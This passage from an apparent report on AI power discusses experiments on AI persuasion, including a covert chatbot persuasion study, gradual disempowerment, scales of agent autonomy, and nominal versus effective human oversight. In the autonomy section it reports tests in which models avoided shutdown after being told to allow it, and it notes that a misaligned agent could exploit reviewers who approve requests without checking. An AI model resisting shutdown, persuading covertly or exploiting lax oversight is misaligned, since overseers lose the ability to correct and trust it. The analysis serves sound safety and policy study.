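|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 12.9 points |

The coaching gave debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

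AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. So a system doesn't need a deep understanding of people to persuade them, and getting facts wrong may barely reduce its persuasiveness.

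In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

Five to 10 months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor humans had a detectable effect on donations. The experiments favoured AI in some ways, because everyone communicated by text, the humans couldn't paste in prepared answers, and the persuaders were strangers. A trusted friend or a good speaker in the same room might be more persuasive.

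### Persuasion in everyday use

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Paying people to discuss a policy ensures that they receive the message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when nobody ensures this.

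They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

- **Covert persuasion.** The chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
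- **Open persuasion.** The chatbot behaved normally for eight weeks. Then, during the final survey, the user had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.
- **Control.** The chatbot behaved normally, and the conversation in the final survey was about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers later converted these results into votes on a hypothetical proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, and covert persuasion shifted it by 1, which was indistinguishable from zero.

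One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up UBI. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics halfway through to increase exposure. But even people who received the argument changed their views much less than people in the open conversation. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words naming UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

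Timing probably explains some of the gap too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had had a suitable conversation in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the covert argument was about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because the people in it were selected by what they chose to talk about.

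The two experiments are compatible because AI is very persuasive once people are willing to discuss a subject at length, but in ordinary use they seldom are. Influence at scale therefore depends on how many people a system reaches as well as how persuasive it is. Suppose a chatbot has a million users who can vote. If secretly altering it for all of them really shifted 1%, that would be 10,000 votes. Open conversations that shifted 21% of participants would produce the same number of votes from about 48,000 people, fewer than 5% of the users.

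Getting people to talk to AI about politics may be hard. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But 0.01% of a hundred million conversations would be 10,000 requests, from people who raised the subject themselves and want an answer. Campaigns can also start conversations by text message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research measures how attitudes change when exposure is forced and ignores whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

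In the UBI experiment, the targets of covert persuasion were also more likely to consider the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people but also annoy more. A determined company may still be able to do more than the experiment showed, since the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade.

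### How advice becomes a decision

An AI system can gain political influence without persuading the public if officials let it make decisions. They may do this without formally handing over authority. At first, a procurement official might use a system to check whether bids are complete. Later the system ranks the bids, and the official still reads them all before choosing. As the rankings prove useful, the official reads only the top three, and then only the system's explanation of why the first is best. Eventually the official must give a reason for departing from the ranking but not for following it. The official still signs every contract, but the system now picks the winners.

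Each step can be sensible. The system may be right more often than the official, and officials are likely to be blamed more for a mistake if they overruled the system than if they followed it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments also have reasons to prefer machines, which can apply policies quickly and consistently and do not build up independent power bases.

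Dahl's subtraction can measure an AI system's power over officials' decisions. Suppose officials give a contract to a certain bidder 95% of the time when the system ranks it first, and 30% of the time when the system ranks it second. The system's power over that decision is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. A government could measure this by giving officials mock tenders with the rankings switched at random. This test is better than counting how often officials disagree with the system, because they might agree with good advice after checking it carefully.

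Being right doesn't by itself give an AI system the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy", a term Rost (2026) cites in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Democracies delegate decisions to experts, such as central bankers, but Rost argues that this works because legislatures can monitor the experts and take the authority back. If a system understands its supervisors much better than they understand it, they may keep the legal power to dismiss it without being able to tell when they should. The UK government could withdraw its 2020 exam algorithm partly because students and teachers could see that the grades looked wrong. No one could check an AI system's advice about a banking crisis so easily.

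### Albania's AI "minister"

The most famous case of delegated authority is Diella, an AI system that the Albanian government presented as a member of its cabinet in September 2025. According to DW, Diella first appeared as a digital assistant that guided citizens through public services on the government's website. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Edi Rama put Diella in charge of overseeing all public procurement contracts and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Corruption was a real problem in Albania. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) cites 30 former high officials prosecuted and 10 convicted in corruption cases.

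Diella's powers were much less clear. TechBriefly (2025) called the appointment symbolic, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18. Firstpost reported that authority to award tenders would move from ministries to the AI platform "step-by-step", and that the government had not disclosed how much human oversight there would be. Parliament did little to clarify the matter. Fortune (2025) reported that its session on the government's programme ended after 25 minutes, and that the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber while the opposition boycotted the vote.

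Evidence that Diella has ever awarded a contract on its own is hard to find, but it demonstrably helped people use government services. At the United Nations in September 2026, Rama said that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (reported in Zëri's *Rama*, 2026). That description fits a digital assistant at least as well as a minister who picks contractors. Diella is therefore good evidence that a government is willing to give an AI system a title, but not that a government has given one much power.

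Even a system that did award contracts would not remove corruption. Nobody can bribe software, but people would still choose the criteria and enter the data. An employee who wanted a particular builder to win could require experience that only that builder has, and the system would apply the rigged rule. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. Safeguards have to cover the people who run the system, whatever the investigation finds.

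### Setting the agenda

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues mention this as an example of what a company might do to steer its users. Whoever or whatever caused it, it was a crude attempt at setting the agenda, and so obvious that it quickly became news. Their own chatbot was subtler and, as a result, seldom brought up its intended subject.

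An AI system can set the agenda much more easily when it sorts information for somebody else. Consult, one of the UK government's Humphrey AI tools, has analysed public feedback in Scotland on rules for cosmetic treatments, according to TechRound. If such a tool grouped a rare but serious complaint under a broad theme like "safety concerns", officials might never discuss the complaint, although they would still make every decision themselves. There is no sign that this happened in Scotland. But an official who reads only the summary could not tell, so somebody should regularly compare it with a sample of the original responses.

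Albania plans to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, and the government expects the assistants to be working by the end of 2026. They would brief members on sessions they missed and suggest responses during debates. The assistants would have no vote, but 83 members are a majority of the 140-seat parliament, so if the assistants shared an underlying model, one mistaken or slanted briefing could reach enough members to pass a law.

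Tumin and Edelmann think AI has created a fourth face of power, which they call "pre-emptive". For example, a system might predict which patients will become seriously ill and move resources to them before any doctor has made a decision. Much of this looks like a faster version of agenda-setting, since the system selects which patients the doctor sees by flagging them as high-risk. The new part is that the system may also act on its forecast, so the last bed may be gone by the time the doctor considers another patient.

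### Shaping what people want

There is less evidence about whether AI shapes people's wants, partly because the effect would be slow. Measuring it requires a comparison group without the same exposure, which will become hard to find if nearly everyone uses similar chatbots.

The closest thing to a test is a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, who paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version made attitudes more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is a modest change in opinion about one subject, much less than a change in what people consider normal. Consulting a chatbot every day for ten years might have a larger effect, or people might stop paying attention to its views.

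Kulveit and colleagues give an example of AI affecting culture by accident. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody and occasionally hostile. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and this material ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, and the episode changed how models behave more than what people want. The personality spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

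### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI system seeks power and no person uses AI to seize it. They think institutions serve people reasonably well today for two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI could do these things instead, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want, and people would have less to bargain with.

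About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies make coffee because people want it and can pay for it, mostly out of wages. If AI replaced most workers, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Ideas that do great harm to their followers have tended to die out because the communities that adopt them fail. If AI systems produced and passed on most ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even as it ruined the people who believed it.

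Governments depend on people too. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens because they need less tax from them. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would need its citizens even less.

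Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose a government taxed AI profits to pay a basic income to people who had lost their jobs. They could buy things again, but they would depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer need their taxes. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but have little say in society's direction. In the worst one, people can't afford to live because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

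Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing this may not be enough to stop it, because a company that keeps its human staff could lose business to one that does not, and a country that restricts AI could fall behind its rivals. The argument is convincing for individual companies but less so for countries, since a government can impose the same rule on every company within its borders. Competition between governments is harder to deal with, because no one can impose a rule on all of them.

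Another objection is that machines have been taking workers' jobs for centuries, and most people are better off for it. The reply is that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to work the machines couldn't do, but AI might eventually do that work too. For that to happen, AI would have to become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, including physical work. Today's robots and AI-run shops are nowhere near that, though the argument could still be right about where things are heading.

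A third reply to the argument is that institutions keep each other in check. Kulveit and colleagues respond with the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. Influence between institutions can therefore harm people as well as protect them. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example also suggests that checks can work slowly while people still have votes.

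People's influence may also depend less on being needed than the argument implies. Norway has a large oil income and is a healthy democracy. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many countries are afraid to upset them. Votes and laws can evidently protect people whose labour the economy does not need. A defender of the argument could answer that Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and that pensioners benefit from living among workers who expect to retire. No society has ever stopped needing people altogether, so there is no historical test of how well votes alone would protect them.

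Governments could at least watch for the change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the role of AI in courts and policymaking. Increases in these measures would not prove that people were losing influence, since they might be delegating work they are happy to give up. Increases would be more worrying if voters or customers also found it harder to reverse decisions they disliked.

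### Influence without an aim

Political power in the ordinary sense belongs to someone with political aims. Opponents can bargain with a minister, threaten to resign or vote the government out, and a minister who meets resistance will look for another way to achieve those aims. A chatbot that slightly favours one policy because of its training data may have no political aim, but it still has power by Dahl's measure if it changes how people vote.

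A political slant that serves no goal is in some ways easier to correct than one that does, because it does not adapt to resistance or evade inspection. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could give chatbots the same prompts over time and look for changes in the political content of the answers. Slants without a common aim may also partly cancel out if people use many different models, but not if everyone uses the same one.

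But people can't bargain with a slant or deter it, and nobody may be looking for it, because no ambitious politician is there to arouse suspicion. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to reverse, because the people adopting AI do have aims. A company wants lower costs and an official wants to clear a backlog of applications, so both may fight to keep a system even though the system itself has no goal of staying in use.

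## Autonomy

Autonomy has at least four parts: working without input, having permission to act without approval, being hard to correct or stop, and continuing to run without human support. A system can have some of these without the others. A translation system that a company can't do without is hard to switch off, but it does nothing until somebody gives it a document. An agent that runs a shop may work for days without instructions, although its owner could shut it down in a minute.

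### Four parts that can come apart

*Working without input* is how far a system gets before it needs an instruction or an answer from a person. A coding agent can turn a one-sentence request into a finished change to a program, but at many companies it has little *permission to act without approval*, because it can't add that change to the product until an engineer agrees. Conversely, an agent might have permission to edit any file and send any email, but get stuck every few minutes and ask what to do next.

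A system can be *hard to correct or stop* without initiative or permission, as the translation system shows. It can also be hard to stop because it acts faster than people can react, or because it resists. Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, takes a lot of initiative but is easy to stop because Andon Labs provides its computing.

*Keeping going without human support* means running without people to supply electricity, repairs and new hardware. No AI system can do this for long, because people still run the power plants and make the chips. Some very simple machines, such as solar-powered weather stations, can run for years without a visit, but they make no decisions and are easy to stop.

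These differences affect which safeguards work. Requiring a manager to approve every payment limits an agent's permission but does not reduce the company's dependence on it, and an off switch helps only if somebody is willing to press it.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers graded machines' independence long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies to sort their own AI agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known later scale is a six-level one for self-driving cars, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted to AI agents in general.

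In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale whose levels describe the role the AI plays. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), instead describes the role left to the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the Google DeepMind scale with other classifications.

| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
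|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No AI | – |
| 1 | Does one task alone; a person directly oversees the rest | AI as tool: automates parts of a task the person controls | User as operator: plans and directs, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over | AI as consultant: has a substantive role, but only when someone asks | User as collaborator: shares the planning and the work |
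| 3 | Does most tasks but needs input for critical decisions | AI as collaborator: works with the person as an equal | User as consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances; a person oversees the rest | AI as expert: leads, with guidance from the person | User as approver: steps in only for obstacles and consequential actions |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight or control | AI as agent: fully autonomous | User as observer: can watch, and can press an emergency off switch |

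Morris's and Feng's scales use level numbers and names differently. Morris's level 2 "consultant" is an AI advising a person who makes the decisions, while Feng's level 3 "consultant" is a person advising an AI that leads the work. A company that calls its product "level 3" should say which scale it is using.

All three scales mainly measure how much an AI does without human input and how much it is permitted to do. The agent at the top level of Feng's scale still has an off switch, so an agent whose switch had stopped working could score no higher. None of the scales measures how much an AI depends on people for electricity and repairs.

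Whether level 5 autonomy exists yet depends on the definition. The Andon Labs agents that ran businesses for 77 hours, with no human allowed to help, fit Feng's description fairly well. They fall far short of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, which requires a system to be able to do every task without oversight.

Another gap is that an agent that chooses its own methods can get the same level as one that chooses its own goals. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates the two. On its scale, a level 4 system asks its own questions and runs its own experiments within a field that people have chosen, and only a level 5 system decides which scientific problems are important. According to the paper, the levels describe how much people intervene and do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. A level 1 tool that analyses data very well could contribute more to science than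 a level 4 system that spends months on an uninteresting question.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They illustrate this with an imagined agent that keeps the same model, tools and computer at every level and is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, they divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the agent plans and does the research but asks which topics to explore further. At level 4, it asks for little more than passwords and approval of the report's format. At level 5, it delivers a finished report without asking anything.

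Morris and colleagues also treat autonomy as a choice about deployment, though they associate higher levels of autonomy with more general systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy separately from a system's other properties, and warn that greater autonomy always means less frequent or weaker human direction.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in real use before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly rather than jumping when better models came out, which suggests that capability alone does not determine autonomy. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice.

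Permission is the only part of autonomy that people can simply set, since working well without input also takes skill. People can therefore grant an agent more autonomy than it is capable of using well, which may be the worst combination of permission and skill.

This makes autonomy hard to test. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails, a user gives it more help each round until it reaches a chosen success rate, and its autonomy level depends on how much help it needed. But both a skilled agent that always waits for approval and an unskilled agent that never asks for anything would fail the first round. The developer could let the skilled agent work alone by removing one rule, so a tester also needs to know why each agent needed help.

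### How often people step in

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer checking each step and instead watching for problems. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

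Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

Much of the human involvement happens because the agent asks for it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. A safety plan that relies on such questions depends on the model's tendency to ask, which a new model might not share.

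Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. If complex tasks are riskier, one would want people to be more involved in them, but it's hard to approve each step when there are hundreds.

73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the actions and sometimes found a person where there was none, so the true figure may be lower. But customers may review work later in ways Anthropic can't see. The data also come from one company's models, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to find.

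### Google's 88% figure

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but that people remained involved. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that, as of September, AI made 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9% of changes counted as fully autonomous. The other 88.1% still needed people to set the direction, correct the agent or rewrite important parts.

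A change counted as fully autonomous if people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions, so even these changes could involve some human direction. The 88.1% could include both an engineer who sent three short messages and one who rewrote a core module. The figure is good evidence that people were still steering most of the work, but it doesn't measure how much effort that took or how carefully anyone checked the result.

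In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes AI that assists scientists in designing, training and debugging its successors. AI can greatly speed up a project while people still direct it.

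AI generates 75% of new code across Google, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The share was 25% in October 2024. As this share rises, human control of the code depends more on the quality of the review and less on writing the code.

### Oversight on paper

A person who has the right to approve or stop an agent's work has *nominal* oversight. The oversight is *effective* only if that person would notice a harmful action and could prevent or undo it in time. Approval rates don't show whether oversight is effective. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, and the reviewer rejects 20. The approval rate is 98% whether the reviewer caught 18 of the harmful changes or only two. A better test is to plant known faults in the work and count how many the reviewer finds.

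Boredom is one reason oversight becomes nominal. Feng and colleagues warn that users at level 4 may start approving requests without thinking, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to get risky actions approved. They add that in safety tests, an agent that can earn money alone may look more dangerous than one that fails without a user's approval, but the risks are similar if the user would approve with a click.

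The amount of work is another reason. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started over 40% of all pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change that somebody can review before it becomes part of a program. Reviewing each of the 110 million for ten minutes would take about 115,000 people working full-time for the month. GitHub has far more users than that, but they have their own work to do.

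Some evidence suggests that reviewers let through more faults from agents than from people. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 changes that five coding agents made to popular open-source projects with 5,044 human changes to the same projects in the same period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. For example, if 10% of human changes needed fixing, about 15% of agent changes would. The agents may have worked on different kinds of problems, so the gap does not prove that the reviewers were careless. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent that made the change. This saves people time but gives them less reason to learn how the code works.

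In other cases, reviewers can't follow the work however hard they try. Feng and colleagues consider tasks so complex that a user who intervenes introduces errors the agent would have avoided. Overruling the agent then tends to make the result worse, while approving everything provides no check. A company might still keep the reviewer so that someone is accountable, but it would be a mistake to count that person as a safeguard.

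AI research may be heading this way. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers expect full automation of the field to impair people's ability to understand and control AI, while others see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that companies have strong incentives to remove people from the process, because the first to automate could gain a decisive advantage. The problem extends beyond AI research. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to check the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

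Reviewers can sometimes check work without following how it was done. If a computer can verify each step of a proof, a mathematician only has to confirm that it proves the right theorem. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, though tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Anthropic expects trust in agents to develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take a lot of effort.

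Anthropic also argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises governments not to require approval of every action. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is probably right that someone who must approve hundreds of trivial edits will stop reading them. Intervening later works only if the damage is reversible and someone notices it in time. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that agents can take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human notices.

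A reasonable compromise is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. These made up just 0.8% of the million actions Anthropic examined. But someone has to identify these actions in advance, and Feng and colleagues doubt that agents can reliably tell which of their actions are consequential.

### A form of power or a multiplier?

Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs constantly in the background without supervision but has only a calculator as a tool. This agent has hardly any power, which makes sense if autonomy multiplies other kinds of power.

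Anthropic's data fit this view. The company had Claude score actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks that a system was still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. Adding the two scores would rank the routine checks as the greater concern (9.1 against 7.7), but multiplying them would rank the chemical work well above the checks (13.9 against 8.8). The scores are too rough for real arithmetic, but they illustrate the problem with adding them.

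The opposing argument is that autonomy always takes control away from somebody. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that people cede more control as systems become more autonomous. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of an agent that gathers evidence for a government policy document. The agent makes many small decisions about which evidence to include and how to present it, which could eventually shift power from officials to systems that are hard to understand or steer. A defender of the multiplier view could reply that the agent's influence over policy already counts as political influence, so counting it again as autonomy would exaggerate the agent's power.

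That reply works for input and permission but not for resistance to correction. A system that can resist correction has power in Weber's sense, regardless of what else it can do. Even the calculator agent would have some power over its owner if the owner could not turn it off.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes tests by the group Palisade Research in which some OpenAI models avoided being shut down, in some cases after being told to allow it. The models were solving basic maths problems in an artificial setting, so the results are evidence that they tend to avoid shutdown, not that they could stop a company's engineers from shutting them down. This tendency would matter more in a more capable system with wider access.

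If an AI system could maintain its own power supply, people could no longer stop it by withholding electricity or repairs. This material independence would not itself give the system any new way to affect people, so an assessor should record it as the loss of a safeguard.

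## How one kind of power leads to another

Someone with money can hire staff, and someone with many followers can run for office. An AI system might also use one kind of power to get another, so an assessor who finds that a system is strong on one dimension has to ask how easily it could convert that strength into other kinds of power. Most of the debate about conversion is over whether a sufficiently intelligent system would get money, influence and control of machines more or less automatically.

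### The argument from human dominance

The usual argument that cognitive power would lead to other kinds of power starts from a comparison with animals. Bostrom's essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, attributes humanity's dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" and not to our muscles or teeth. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the book (*Superintelligence*, 2014) adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed us in general intelligence, our fate might depend on them in the same way.

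This argument is weaker than it looks, because our species is about 300,000 years old and lived in small bands with stone tools for nearly all of that time. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. A farmer with a tractor has more techne than an equally clever farmer with a hoe. Our brains have changed little since the Stone Age, so most of the growth in human power since then looks like growth in techne.

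Still, a commenter on *Superintelligence 8* points out that Stone Age people spread across the planet and chimpanzees did not, so some of our advantage must have come early. Another comment suggests that the advantage came from storing and passing on knowledge, not from general intelligence. That would still be a reason for concern about AI, because AI systems should be very good at passing on knowledge. One system can send another a complete file in seconds, while children need years of schooling to learn what adults already know.

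Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, doubts that faster thinking adds much, arguing that it only saves time. A machine that runs at a tenth of the speed can do all the same things if given ten times as long. That is true of a machine working alone, but power also depends on what opponents can do. A company that needs ten hours to repair a flaw in its software is safe from an attacker who needs 20 hours to exploit it, but not from the same attacker running ten times as fast, who needs only two.

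Davis also accuses Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence means "virtual omnipotence". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom never claimed this. The reply seems fair, but it doesn't answer Davis's main doubt, which is that a large gain in intelligence might bring only a small gain in power.

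Bostrom also argues that a system strong in AI research could build whatever skills it lacked. This is probably the best-supported part of the case, since METR's evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. But this may have limits. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

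Even complete success would supply only skills. A system with poor social skills might design a successor that could win over a board of directors, but that ability would not give the successor a seat on the board.

Some versions of the argument skip this step. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI researchers define artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Such a system would be powerful by definition, which leaves open whether intelligence alone would make it powerful. They also point out that in one year Go programs went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. But a Go program can practise against itself millions of times and doesn't need anyone's permission to make a move.

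### Authority, trust and tools

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Patel observes that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, physicists don't run the world, and the most powerful people don't stand out for that skill.

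This is right about where a president's power comes from, but it doesn't show that intelligence is unimportant. Among professional basketball players, height may be a poor predictor of who is best, but very few short people become professionals. Intelligence could likewise matter a lot for getting near the top and much less for who reaches it.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, answers Patel differently. It argues that powerful people do get as much intelligence as they can, by hiring the physicists. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because a person also needs courage and goals. A computer needs no courage, gets its goals from its users, and can hire people and other AI systems.

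Politicians hire physicists and not the other way round, which suggests that it is easier to use authority to obtain intelligence than the reverse. Cheap AI may widen this difference. If every company can rent the same brilliant model, its reasoning gives none of them much advantage, and things that nobody can copy, such as an official position or a trusted name, become more valuable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Patel. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they consider "superintelligence" an incoherent idea as people usually conceive of it. They argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. In their view, safety therefore depends on how much power people give AI systems, which people can limit with ordinary measures like audits, monitoring,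 fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs.

*AI is not normal technology* argues that people used their intelligence to develop their tools. It also objects to comparing AI with a person who has AI's help, because any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in the person. In chess, people thought for years that a human and a computer together were stronger than a computer alone, but from about 2013 the human no longer added anything.

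Chess only partly supports this objection. A human partner who doesn't improve decisions may still have the right to make them, and a bank won't pay out on a machine's signature just because the machine is better at finance. But AI systems can use tools too, so an argument that power comes from tools is a reason to be careful about which tools AI gets, not a reason to think that AI will stay weak.

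By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They criticise many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, for assuming that superintelligence would remove these obstacles. The opposing essay replies that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not AI. That is true, but institutions control money, offices and armies, so their slowness greatly affects how fast AI could gain the other kinds of power. That slowness offers less protection if institutions compete, since a slow company can lose its business to a faster one.

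A system's abilities might also not survive its attempt to gain power. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) argues that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, including its environment, its technology and other agents, and that the agent's performance will generally not survive a change of context. A system trying to gain power would keep changing its own context. For example, an agent that writes excellent software for a company might do badly if it had to find its own customers and keep its own servers running.

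### Many copies as a group

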